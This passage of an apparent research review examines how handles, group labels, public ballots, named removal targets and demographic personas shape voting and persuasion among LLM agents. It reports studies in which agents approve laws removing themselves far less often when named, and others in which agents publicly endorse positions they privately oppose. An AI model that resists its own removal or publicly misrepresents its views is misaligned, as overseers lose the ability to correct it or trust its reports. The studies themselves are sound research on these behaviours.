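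We should expect a score near zero here, since nothing in the prompt identifies which candidate belongs to which group, and the candidates write no messages whose style the agent could recognise. The test confirms that agents had found their group-mates through the handles and not through another clue, such as the order of the candidates, but it does not show that they had become impartial. When the labels were visible, switching to fresh handles changed favouritism by no more than 0.4 points on 11 models and by at most 1.4 on the rest, so the label was enough to connect a new handle to the group's past.

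To find out what agents learn from the record, Chen replaced the ten live rounds with scripted ones, keeping the candidates' handles and hiding the labels. The table gives favouritism in points for nine of the 18 models. The last column is for a script in which each group favours itself, but the candidate from the agent's own group gave the agent only 0 to 2 points each time, while the outsider gave it 8 to 10.

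| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy group-mate, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.56 | 1.35 | −5.28 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.23 | 1.18 | −8.10 | −5.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
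| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Every model favoured outsiders when its group-mates had done so, which an agent with a fixed loyalty to its group would not do. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have observed. In live games, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions, so its log never contained any favouritism to copy. It did copy favouritism when a script supplied it. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but showed little favouritism towards its own under any script.

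A simpler explanation is that the models continue whatever pattern they find in the log. This probably accounts for some of the effect, since GPT-4.1 scored 5.36 when the log contained only its own past allocations. It fits the last column less well. The pattern between the groups there is the same as in the first column, but 11 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the outsider that had been generous to them, and only the four smallest continued to favour their group.

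Showing the labels in that test made the individual's record count for less. GPT-4.1 went from −1.62 to 0.5 and GPT-4o from −1.27 to 1.4, so both now slightly favoured the stingy group-mate. A persistent handle can therefore increase group favouritism by revealing the group, but it can also reduce it by revealing the individual. For mid-sized models, which effect is stronger may depend on whether the label appears next to the handle.

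The size of the history effect depends on the prompt's wording. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the effect on GPT-4.1-mini vanished, falling from 3.77 to −0.10. Chen makes the strong claim about history only for the nine more capable OpenAI models. Each agent divided points on its own, with no group decision. In a vote, each agent would also have to consider what the others will do.

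### Who can see how an agent votes

If votes are public, a persistent handle also lets peers judge the voter. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes agents more likely to vote with the people around them. The agent, agent_00, is in a meeting of 20 that will decide by majority whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. In the prompt, the researchers give it a private preference, say for the apple, and tell it that everyone it asked informally prefers the banana. The agent then returns only its vote.

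The two ballots differ in only one sentence. The named ballot says that the group will record the agent's name and vote and show them to every member, while the secret ballot says that "your individual vote is not revealed to others". The conformity rate is the share of votes for the fruit the peers prefer, over 120 runs per condition. Some runs swap the two fruits to cancel out any preference for one of them.

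Fruit was a deliberate choice. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished conforming to be accepted, or to avoid conflict, from conforming because the others may be right. They called these normative and informational influence. On an exam question the two are hard to separate, since a majority is also evidence about the answer. Here there is no correct answer, and the peers' opinions are the same on both ballots, so

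$$\text{normative conformity} = r_{\text{named}} - r_{\text{secret}},$$

where $r$ is the conformity rate. Subtracting the rate on the secret ballot removes any tendency to follow the peers that has nothing to do with being watched. To measure informational influence, Bito and colleagues changed what the peers knew. One version of the prompt states that they have seen the room and recorded its wall colour and lighting, and the other states that they have not.

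Four of the six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama-3.1-70B) conformed more on the named ballot. Bito and colleagues chart the sizes of these differences but state only one rate in the text, that Llama-3.1-70B voted with its peers 100% of the time on the named ballot. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot by itself, but its conformity rose substantially when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review. It also rose when the peers were regular teammates the agent would keep working with. Better-informed peers raised conformity in five models. Llama-3.1-8B did not react to anything, including the peers' information, so its result doesn't show a special resistance to social pressure.

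The 120 runs are weaker evidence than they seem because Bito and colleagues ran five of the six models with little or no randomness, so repeats of the same prompt give nearly identical results, and all the prompts concern one question about fruit. The other people in the meeting are also imaginary. The agent only reads a sentence about being watched, which it could take as a hint that it should care, much as agents could with the group labels. The experiment does establish that one line about disclosure can change votes when everything else in the prompt stays the same.

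Bito and colleagues also looked for the two motives inside Llama-3.1-70B. They measured how its activations changed when the ballot became public and when the peers became better informed. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two changes pointed in different directions. However, a sentence about ballots and a sentence about wall colours would probably also affect any model's activations differently, whether or not it conforms for two reasons.

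Another test returned to remembered handles by adding the minutes of two earlier meetings to the prompt. In those meetings, agent_57 spoke first, others agreed with it and its proposal won. When agent_57 then recommended a fruit, four of the six models followed it more often than they followed a speaker who had not appeared in the minutes. In another version, agent_57 wore a green shirt in the minutes, and an unknown speaker, agent_38, wore green or yellow. Three models followed agent_38 more often when it wore green, one followed it less often, and two never followed it. This result is weaker than Chen's with labelled strangers, but in both cases an unknown agent gained some of a known agent's influence by sharing a tag with it.

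If agents vote differently when others can see them, a public count may misrepresent what they think. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 16 of the 20 agents in each group privately opposed a position before a discussion. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of these dissenters went along with it in public. Because the private check came before the discussion, it can't rule out that some of them changed their minds, but agents sometimes describe their agreement as a concession. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), a Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agent on a promotion committee said off the record that its vote was "a concession based purely on personal loyalty to the sponsor". The experimenters had given it a social reason to agree, so the remark may reflect the scenario more than a habit of the model.

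A public vote is sometimes better than a secret one. In the groups studied in *Believed but Not Said* (2026), one agent kept arguing for a false claim, and the others came to accept it privately but rarely endorsed it in public. A secret ballot there could have given the false claim more votes than an open one.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) examined what agents retain after they give in to a unanimous majority. In three of four models, the agents' activations still represented the fact behind their original answer. They also represented the fact behind their peers' answer, so it is hard to tell from this which of the two an agent believed. In the same experiment, Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8% of the time when it could see its own earlier answer and 89% of the time when it could not. The fruit prompts always remind the agent of its preference, so the conformity rates might be quite different without the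 reminder.

### Named and counted targets

A ballot can also name the agent that stands to lose from the result. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had five agents share a fishery and write its laws as short computer programs. Each agent needs seven fish per round. The fish left in the lake double after each round, up to the lake's capacity. In the harshest version of the game, the capacity falls to 56, so the group can take 28 fish per round without shrinking the stock, which is enough for only four of the five agents.

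Before each vote, software runs the proposed law on a copy of the game and lists its effects on the ballot, for example "Kate: REMOVED from the game". Of the 701 laws that could remove members, 689 contained no agent's name. The test run shows which agents the law would remove, who can include the law's own author. In the harshest game, without extended reasoning, authors voted for their own law 66.1% of the time when the ballot named only other agents and 18.9% when it named the author.

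Those were different laws in different situations, so Rehm also ran a controlled test with a single law. When fish run short, the law caps every agent's catch and removes any agent that could not survive on its last catch and savings. Rehm changed one number to make the removal happen either at once or only in a later crisis. For an immediate removal, the ballot either names the agent or gives only a count ("1 agent: REMOVED from the game"). For a later one, it either lists no effects or adds a line naming the agent that the law will remove if the stock falls to 10.

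Eight models cast 1,913 usable votes on these ballots. The table shows the approval percentages for laws that would remove the voter and laws that would remove a peer, first without the name and then with it.

| Model | Voter, at once | Peer, at once | Voter, later | Peer, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 3 | 100 → 27 | 100 → 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 |
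| GPT-5.4 Nano | 3 → 7 | 3 → 10 | 0 → 13 | 0 → 13 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33 → 3 | 30 → 17 | 40 → 27 | 50 → 40 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 10 → 7 | 10 → 7 | 57 → 3 | 53 → 23 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 37 → 0 | 23 → 3 | 93 → 47 | 97 → 97 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 23 → 13 | 43 → 60 | 67 → 3 | 63 → 97 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4 → 0 | 19 → 19 | 38 → 0 | 52 → 56 |
| All models | 14.0 → 3.8 | 16.0 → 14.8 | 53.8 → 15.3 | 56.1 → 50.6 |

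Naming the voter lowered approval much more than naming a peer did. Rehm reports this in odds, the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no". Across immediate and later removals combined, naming a peer multiplied the odds of approval by 0.68 (95% interval 0.44 to 1.05), so the result is compatible with no effect. Naming the voter itself multiplied the odds by a further 0.12 (0.06 to 0.24). The two factors multiply to about 0.08, so seeing its own name cut a voter's odds of approval to roughly a twelfth.

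The immediate removals give the cleanest comparison of a name with a count, because nothing else on the ballot changes. In these removals, the effect depends on GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B. Without these two models, naming raised approval by 0.8 points for voters and peers combined, which could easily be due to chance. Four of the other models approved their own removal in at most 4% of cases even when the ballot gave only a count, so a name could hardly lower their approval further.

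For later removals, the effect on voters is larger and more general. Seven of the eight models became less willing to approve their own removal, and the average drop was 38.6 points. The named ballot also contains an extra sentence about the removal, so the name isn't the only difference. But the same sentence with a peer's name lowered approval by 5.5 points on average, so about 33 points of the drop depend on whose name it is. Models also reacted to a peer's name in opposite ways, with Sonnet's approval falling by 33 points and Mistral Small's rising by the same amount.

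Eight models are a small sample. When Rehm treated each model as one observation and corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the naming effects remained significant. The result is well supported for most of the models Rehm tested but much less certain for other models.

Giving voters a count instead of a name does not fully hide the target. Every ballot lists the state of each agent, and the agent at risk is the only one that caught five fish when it needed seven, so voters could have worked out which agent would be removed. They approved their own removal almost as often as a peer's, 53.8% against 56.1% for later removals. This may not be a sign of impartiality, because many of them may not have noticed that they were voting on themselves.

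Timing had a larger effect than naming. An immediate removal passed 15.0% of the time when only a count was shown, while a later removal passed 55.0% of the time when no name or effects were shown. Rehm's main comparison, between 8% approval for an immediate, named removal and 55% for a later, unnamed one, therefore mostly reflects the delay.

### What each arrangement hides and what it costs

| Arrangement | What other agents can't see | What the group gives up |
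|---|---|---|
| Persistent handle, no label | Model family or group, unless the record reveals it | Little, since agents can still reward or punish past conduct |
| Fresh handle | Past conduct | Individual reputations, good and bad |
| Secret vote | Who voted for what | The ability to question a voter or trace repeated mistakes |
| Unnamed target | Who will bear the cost, unless they work it out | A chance for that agent to object |

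With fresh handles, agents can't hold one another responsible for earlier behaviour. In another of Chen's scripts, one member of the agent's group was caught cheating. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents then gave that member none of the ten points, while their favouritism towards uninvolved group members changed by less than one point. A new handle would let the cheat escape this penalty. If the group labels stay visible, agents judge by the group's record instead and can't tell the cheat from innocent group-mates. Anyone who issues fresh handles to prevent favouritism should therefore remove the group labels too, including those in the logs.

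Changing every handle at the same time also seems wise. On 11 of the models, agents gave about nine points to an established member of their group and one to a newcomer from another group. If only one agent's handle changed, that agent might look like a newcomer too.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, keeps votes secret only until voting closes. Each agent first submits a hash, a code computed from its vote that doesn't reveal the vote but would no longer match if the agent changed it. The agents disclose their votes once all the hashes are in. This prevents the herding that Tian and colleagues found with visible running votes. It would do less against the pressure in the fruit experiment, because each agent knows that its peers will eventually see its vote.

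For permanent secrecy, the protocol paper suggests a system in which each agent can verify that its vote was counted but nobody can link a vote to a voter. The group then can't tell which members keep voting for bad entries, but voters' reasons can replace some of that information. Every vote carries a tag such as "accurate" or "unsourced", so if the group later retracts many entries that voters tagged "well-sourced", it knows which kind of judgement went wrong.

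An operator could also hide votes from peers and keep the names for its own records. Whether that removes the pressure depends on whose opinion the agent responds to. GPT-5.1 reacted to a performance review and not to its peers' knowledge of its vote, but Bito and colleagues tested the review only on named ballots. Rehm also lists private ballots among the untested changes to the fishery. In a small pilot with four models, Rehm put agents under pressure over the reasons they gave in public, including threats and a reward for silence. None of these clearly changed the agents' votes, which suggests that the results of the fruit experiment may not apply to decisions with more at stake.

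Leaving the target unnamed makes a removal easier to pass, whether or not the group needs it. In Rehm's first run of the controlled test, voters approved the later, unnamed removal 49.1% of the time even when the lake could feed everyone. Across all versions of the live game, agents enacted 66 laws that could remove members but named nobody at the time of the vote, and 24 of these came from games in which a member was later removed.

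Names also let voters demand a fair procedure. In a separate test of a law that removed one named agent, Rehm told some voters that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. None of these existed, and approval of a peer's removal fell from 50.0% to 22.5%. Telling voters that the removed agent would not survive lowered approval only to 39.6%. Voters can't check such requirements when a ballot lists only "1 agent", because they don't know which agent's record to examine.

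## Human names and demographic cues in choosing a leader

Human names such as "Steve" and "Rose" suggest gender or ethnic background, unlike labels such as "Qwen" and "teal". They also let researchers compare agents with people. In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) had groups of people elect a leader with and without such names, and then had language-model agents play the same people.

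### Electing a leader on a life raft

In the task, called Lost at Sea, participants choose which of two items, such as a seat cushion or a mirror, would be more useful to people stranded on a raft. An answer counts as correct if it matches the choice of a panel of survival experts. Qian and colleagues recruited 748 people online, mostly from the UK, and put them in groups of four, balanced between those who used the pronouns "he/him" and those who did not.

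Each participant first judged five pairs of items alone. The group then discussed the items in a text chat, and each member rated from 0 to 10 how much they wanted to lead. The two members with the highest scores became candidates, and everyone ranked the other members. The winner judged five new pairs, and the group's bonus depended on the result.

In 88 groups, participants chose their own names, avatars and pronouns, which appeared beside their messages. In the other 99, participants appeared as animals such as "Bear" and "Cat".

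Everyone also answered the five new pairs alone, which shows afterwards who would have been the best leader. The optimal leader gap is

$$\Delta = S_{\text{best}} - S_{\text{elected}},$$

where $S$ is a member's score on those pairs. Qian and colleagues report it as a percentage and split it by cause. It counts as self-exclusion if the best member was not a candidate, and as peer-exclusion if that member stood and lost.

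With names shown, men won 57 of 88 elections (65%), although they were hardly better at the task (3.21 correct answers out of five, against 3.14 for the others). With animal aliases, they won 54 of 99 (55%). The leader gap fell from 14.5% to 10.7% because peer-exclusion dropped from 9.5% to 4.2%, while self-exclusion rose slightly. Men were more willing to lead in both conditions, by 1.2 points with names and 0.8 with aliases. The aliases therefore seem to have affected votes more than willingness to lead.

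This is weaker evidence for aliases than it looks. The study tests each share of male winners against 50%, and only the share with names is significantly higher, but that doesn't show that the two shares differ from each other. The gap between them is 10 points with a standard error of about seven, so it could be due to chance.

### Mirrors and masks

Each agent received the profile of one participant, including age, sex, ethnicity, leadership experience, attitude to risk, and opinion on whether men or women make better leaders. The prompt included the line "You are not a neutral observer—you are this person." The agents rated their willingness to lead, voted, and did the survival task, but they read the human group's chat instead of holding their own discussion.

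Qian and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 3.5, their developers' newest small models in April 2025, and later added the open-weight Gemma 3. They ran each model with names and with aliases. In a third condition, the agents had aliases and no profile.

The table gives percentages in that order. The middle column covers only elections with both men and others as candidates, and can be calculated from the published counts.

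| | Male leaders | Male leaders, mixed candidates | Leader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65 → 55 | 66 → 55 | 14.5 → 10.7 |
| Gemini | 61 → 58 → 59 | 59 → 49 → 58 | 10.7 → 9.3 → 11.3 |
| GPT | 50 → 59 → 54 | 49 → 54 → 54 | 8.0 → 9.5 → 10.3 |
| Claude | 57 → 73 → 52 | 54 → 65 → 50 | 2.0 → 4.2 → 6.1 |
| Gemma | 58 → 55 → 51 | 53 → 43 → 52 | 12.5 → 11 → 12.9 |

Gemini matched the human groups most closely. With names shown, it elected the same person as the human group 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When aliases replaced the names, the share of mixed-gender elections won by men fell about as much as it did among people. Men's share of all Gemini elections barely changed because its male agents put themselves forward more often than its other agents did.

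The paper also calls GPT a mirror because it matched the human choice more often than chance. But men won exactly half of GPT's elections when names were visible, so GPT did not reproduce the bias toward male leaders that a mirror should show.

Claude masked human bias when names were shown. It rarely elected the leader humans chose, and its leader gap was only 2.0%. When aliases replaced the names, men's share of the leaders it elected rose from 57% to 73%. Qian and colleagues suggest that visible identities had prompted Claude to correct for bias, and that it fell back on male-coded habits without them.

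About half of that rise came from a change in who stood for election. All the candidates were men in 11 of Claude's 88 groups with names and in 25 of its 99 groups with aliases. If men had still won 54% of the mixed elections, the increase in all-male fields alone would have raised their overall share of wins to 65%. The change in candidates may have contributed more than this, since a mixed field can still contain two men and only one other candidate.

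Claude's small leader gap is also poor evidence of better judgement. Nearly all its agents got similar scores, so electing the wrong one made little difference. In 82 of its 88 groups with names, at least one man and one other member shared the top score, compared with only 32 of the 88 human groups. Claude's agents averaged 2.84 correct answers, so if the best agent in a typical group had 3, a leader chosen at random would fall short by 0.16 points on average, or about 3% of the five available. The gap also grew across the three conditions as the agents' scores became more spread out, which could explain why Claude seemed to choose worse without names.

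The agents had little information to help them choose a leader in any case. The chat showed how a human participant had reasoned, but the leader's score came from the agent playing that participant. A persuasive human argument about fishing nets is weak evidence of whether the agent will answer the next five questions correctly.

### Taking away the persona

Without profiles, male and other agents no longer differed in their willingness to lead. With aliases, the difference for Claude had been 1.3 points, larger than the human difference of 0.8. Gemini and GPT also stopped matching the human groups' choices, which they had matched with aliases only where people had elected a man. Qian and colleagues conclude that agents need demographic context to simulate a group.

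However, the profile also included the participant's survival experience, leadership experience and attitude to risk, any of which could help predict who would volunteer. Without profiles, nearly all GPT agents rated their willingness to lead at 6 or 7, so the ballot no longer reflected which people had wanted to lead. The agents could therefore have judged the chat as before and still elected someone else. Removing only age, sex and ethnicity would better test the paper's conclusion.

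### A faithful simulation or a good decision

The two images in the paper's title stand for different aims. A researcher may want to know whether a voting rule leads groups to pass over capable women. Agents that always elect the best candidate would make a bad rule look harmless, so the simulation has to include the voters' bias. A company whose agents choose a coordinator for real work wants them to choose without that bias. Agreement with people therefore can't measure quality for both, because a vote that reproduces human bias can be useful to the researcher but a failure for the company.

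The prompts in this experiment were written for the first aim. An agent that ignored its character's prejudice would disobey its instructions, even if the result were fairer. Gemini's results with profiles also don't show how it would choose a leader without an assigned profile, such as that of a 66-year-old man with opinions about women as leaders.

Agents told to imitate people may not do so accurately either. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared agents with a real deliberative poll, in which citizens give their opinions, discuss the issues and answer again. Agents built from the participants' records failed to match the first round of opinions, and they discounted arguments attributed to peers. A simulation can be wrong about both what people think and how they influence one another.

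### Whose arguments prevail

In debates between agents with personas, bias can work against the groups that people tend to favour. Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, gave one agent a gender or race and paired it with an agent that had no persona. The two disagreed about a graduate-level science question or a contested claim, such as whether police officers should have to wear body cameras. Both agents' opening arguments were written in advance, so the same argument could appear under any label. The table shows how often the agent without a persona switched to the other's position, in per cent.

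| Task and model | Woman | Man | Black | White | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, GPT-4o | 86.8 | 85.5 | 82.4 | 80.7 | 82.7 |
| Science, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.9 | 43.6 | 54.5 | 46.1 | 40.8 |
| Science, DeepSeek-V3 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 53.2 | 57.2 |
| Claims, GPT-4o | 77.0 | 71.6 | 77.5 | 66.4 | 67.9 |
| Claims, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44.6 | 40.8 | 47.5 | 34.6 | 38.3 |
| Claims, DeepSeek-V3 | 80.4 | 76.7 | 82.1 | 72.5 | 75.4 |

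The label "Black" drew more agreement than "White" in all six rows, by an average of 7.5 points. "Woman" drew more agreement than "man" in five rows, and the average difference across all six was 3.5 points. Li and colleagues compare this with public distrust of elites. Alternatively, models trained to avoid prejudice may overcorrect, which would also explain why an explicit word such as "Black" has a larger effect on contested claims than on science questions. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

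The labels matter less than the models' general tendency to yield. Even without personas, GPT-4o abandoned a correct science answer for a wrong one 89.0% of the time. In the single-round persuasion tests, Li and colleagues had agents state their position without giving reasons, because two of the models otherwise rarely changed their answers in the first round.

When both agents had personas, they usually agreed more with a peer of the same gender or race. On contested claims, Gemini switched 46.0% of the time when the two agents shared a race, compared with 33.7% across all pairs. This pattern resembles the camps that formed around model-family labels.

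The same demographic groups also had an advantage in longer exchanges. After five rounds on the science questions, the agents settled on the woman's initial answer about 8% more often than on the man's. On contested claims, Black agents persuaded White agents more often than the reverse, by nearly 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini and 24% on DeepSeek-V3. But the agents had written new arguments in character during these exchanges. They may have been swayed by the other agent's label, or their own personas may have led some of them to argue better or concede less.

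### What a persona does to its bearer

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave agents richer personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Pairs of agents argued for up to five rounds about who was at fault in 131 everyday conflicts taken from Reddit. Each agent's system prompt contained its persona. The procedure, as described, did not show that persona to the opponent, so any effect had to come through what the agent wrote or how it responded.

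Ideology and personality mattered most. Libertarian-left personas were the most effective in these debates, and authoritarian-right personas did poorly. The gender pattern in GPT-4o was the opposite of the one in Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.

"Effective" here can mean either that debates often end in agreement or that the agreed verdict often matches an agent's initial one. Agents with agreeable personalities reached agreement more often, but less agreeable agents were more likely to have their initial verdict adopted. An agent told that it is agreeable may simply concede, so a debate can end in agreement without that agent having persuaded anyone.

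Giving a model a persona can also change its judgement before any debate begins. On a five-point scale where higher numbers mean more blame for the narrator's opponent, GPT-4o averaged 2.72 as an outside observer, 3.30 when told to imagine being the narrator, and 1.82 when told to imagine being the opponent.

Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, separately tested the effect of a demographic persona on the agent that has it and on a peer that is told about it. They paired an agent that had a persona with a peer that had none. In the first test, they hid the persona from the peer and measured how often the agent with the persona adopted the peer's answer. In the second, they told the peer about the persona and measured how much this changed the peer's tendency to switch answers.

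Across eight open-weight models and about 8 million conversations, an agent's own persona had a more widespread effect on its behaviour than the labels it saw on its peers. Agents playing Black, older or female characters held on to their answers more than those playing White, young or male ones, mainly in the Ministral 3 and Qwen3 models. Peers' labels had a consistent effect only in GLM 4.7 Flash, which was more receptive to peers labelled "Black" than to those labelled "White", and to peers labelled "female" than to those labelled "male".

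These results agree with those of Li and colleagues on the direction of the bias but suggest that the label matters less. This may be partly because Tang and colleagues took their questions from tests of social bias, where an agent playing a Black or older person may have a reason to stand firm, whereas Li and colleagues had removed claims about gender and race. Tang and colleagues also counted a result as consistent only if it was significant on all three of their question sets, so smaller label effects could have gone unreported.

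### Swapping the label and keeping the text

A persona can change how an agent writes, which can affect a group even if no one sees a label. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that all 13 models it tested produced persuasive language that differed in stereotypical ways depending on whether the prompt specified a woman or a man. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), agents that negotiated a budget had more influence when their instructions made them wordier or less cooperative. A persona that leads an agent to write longer messages could therefore win it more votes, even if it has a neutral name such as "agent_3".

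Separating the two effects takes four conditions. An agent writes one argument as a man and one as a woman, and readers see each text under both labels. Suppose these are the shares of readers who adopt the argument's conclusion:

| | Labelled "man" | Labelled "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Written as a man | 40% | 46% |
| Written as a woman | 44% | 50% |

An ordinary experiment compares only the 40% with the 50% and finds a 10-point difference. Reading across the rows shows that the label accounts for 6 of those points, and reading down the columns shows that the writing accounts for 4. If the two effects were in opposite directions, they could cancel out and the ordinary comparison could miss both.

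The texts must not reveal the writer's identity, since a phrase such as "as a mother" would contradict one of the labels. A label can also contain several cues. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) first changed names and pronouns together in otherwise identical profiles, then changed only the pronouns of a character called Alex Wilson. Keeping the name the same prevents any associations it might have, such as age or class, from affecting the comparison.

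Only the readers' first response gives a clean result. The readers should also have no persona of their own. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) called one copy of a model a "junior trainee" and another a "senior expert and team leader". When they rated film reviews, the junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%. This difference is much larger than the demographic labels produced, but each agent knew both titles, so the junior may have deferred because its partner was senior or because it was junior itself.

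The Lost at Sea chats would suit such a test. In one, a participant called Jon argues for netting over rope because netting can catch fish, and another member changes her mind. The agent playing Steve then ranks Jon first for being decisive and confident. Jon's messages all show the pronouns "he/him", so the ranking could reflect his argument, his manner or his gender. An experimenter could replace Jon with "Joan (she/her)" or "Bear" in the same chat and ask agents without personas to vote again. If Joan lost votes that Jon and Bear both received, the female name would be the cause.

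## Telling a group which member is the expert

Most of the labels so far were poor guides to who was likely to be right. Copies of one model are equally skilled, a colour tag is unrelated to skill, and the doctor persona was no more accurate than the general assistant. The strongest argument against anonymity is that it hides information the group could use when members differ in skill.

### What an expert's vote is worth

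Suppose three agents answer a question with two options. One is right 90% of the time, the other two are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is correct if the expert and at least one other agent are right, or if the expert is wrong and both others are right:

$$0.9\,(1 - 0.4^2) + 0.1 \times 0.6^2 = 0.756 + 0.036 = 0.792.$$

An equal vote therefore gets 79.2% of questions right, while a group that knows which member is the expert and copies its answer gets 90%. The difference comes from questions on which the two weaker agents outvote the expert, because the expert is right on four out of five of them.

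The best way to count the votes follows from Bayes' theorem. Let agent $i$ be right with probability $p_i$ whichever option is correct, and let both options be equally likely beforehand. If the agents in set $F$ vote for option A and those in set $G$ vote for option B, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{votes})}{P(B \mid \text{votes})} = \prod_{i \in F} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \; \prod_{i \in G} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

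Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Each vote then has the weight

$$w_i = \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

and the option with the larger total wins. The expert's weight is log 9, or 2.20, and each of the others has log 1.5, or 0.41. Together the weaker agents have 0.81, so they can never outvote the expert. It would take six of them to do that. An agent that guesses has a weight of zero.

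*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves a similar result for $K$ options, assuming that an agent's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. The weight becomes $\log[(K-1)p_i/(1-p_i)]$. With four options, three agents with 60% accuracy would outvote the expert if they agreed, because independent agents rarely choose the same wrong answer.

Language models often choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

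### Correlated errors change the weights

Agents from one model family are especially likely to share mistakes. Let the two 60% agents have a correlation of $\rho$ between their being right on the same question. Both are then right with probability $0.36 + 0.24\rho$ and both wrong with probability $0.16 + 0.24\rho$, so when they agree, their joint weight is

$$\log \frac{0.36 + 0.24\rho}{0.16 + 0.24\rho}.$$

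Two agents that are each right 60% of the time have a combined weight of 0.81 if they are independent, 0.54 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.41 if they are always right or wrong together, since they then count as one agent. Correcting for correlation can reverse a decision. If the group's best member is right only 65% of the time, its weight is 0.62, so two independent 60% agents should outvote it, but two with a correlation of 0.5 should not.

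Adding more agents doesn't solve this. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models each agent's errors with a hidden score that correlates with the other agents' scores. As the number of agents grows, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $p$ is each agent's accuracy, $\rho$ is now the correlation between the hidden scores, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p = 0.6$ and a correlation of only 0.1, an unlimited number of agents would reach 79%. With a correlation of 0.5 they would reach 64%.

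The best weight for an agent's vote can even be negative. Suppose an agent from the expert's model family is right 60% of the time and misses every question that the expert misses. The expert must then be right whenever the two disagree, while agreement lowers the odds that the expert is right from 9:1 to 6:1.

A family name can thus be useful even to a group that knows everyone's accuracy, because votes from the same family may repeat one another. The group should discount agreement within a family. The models that Soffer and colleagues tested did roughly the opposite, giving less weight to peers from other families.

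### Teams that know who the expert is

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents make good use of an expert. For five benchmarks, they formed teams of four different models, such as GPT-5, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.5. The agents answered alone, discussed the question for four rounds and then voted. In one condition, the prompt also identified the agent with the most expertise on that question, without saying that its answer was right. The table shows the percentage of 100 questions answered correctly.

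| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Teams that knew which member was the expert fell short of the figures in the last column by 3.7% to 24.2%. Pappu and colleagues conclude that such teams fall short of their expert by 6.3% to 41.1%, but that range comes from the same calculation for teams that didn't know who the expert was. Naming the expert raised accuracy on four of the five benchmarks, and on those four the team also beat its best single model.

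Neither comparison is entirely fair. The last column counts a weak model's lucky guess as expertise, so no realistic group could reach it. But the experimenters used the answer key to decide whom to name, so anyone told the name could skip the discussion and take that agent's answer. Teams that were told still lost up to 11.5 points by deliberating. With 100 questions per benchmark, chance could explain differences of a few points.

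The clearest evidence of wasted expertise comes from three ranking tasks in which the experimenters controlled what each agent knew. In two, agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire at sea. In the third, they ranked four candidates for student president. One agent received the expert information, and the experimenters prompted the others to adopt its complete ranking and to avoid "compromising or averaging". The table shows the total distance from the correct ranking, so lower is better.

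| Task | Expert alone | Four experts | One expert, not named | One expert, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

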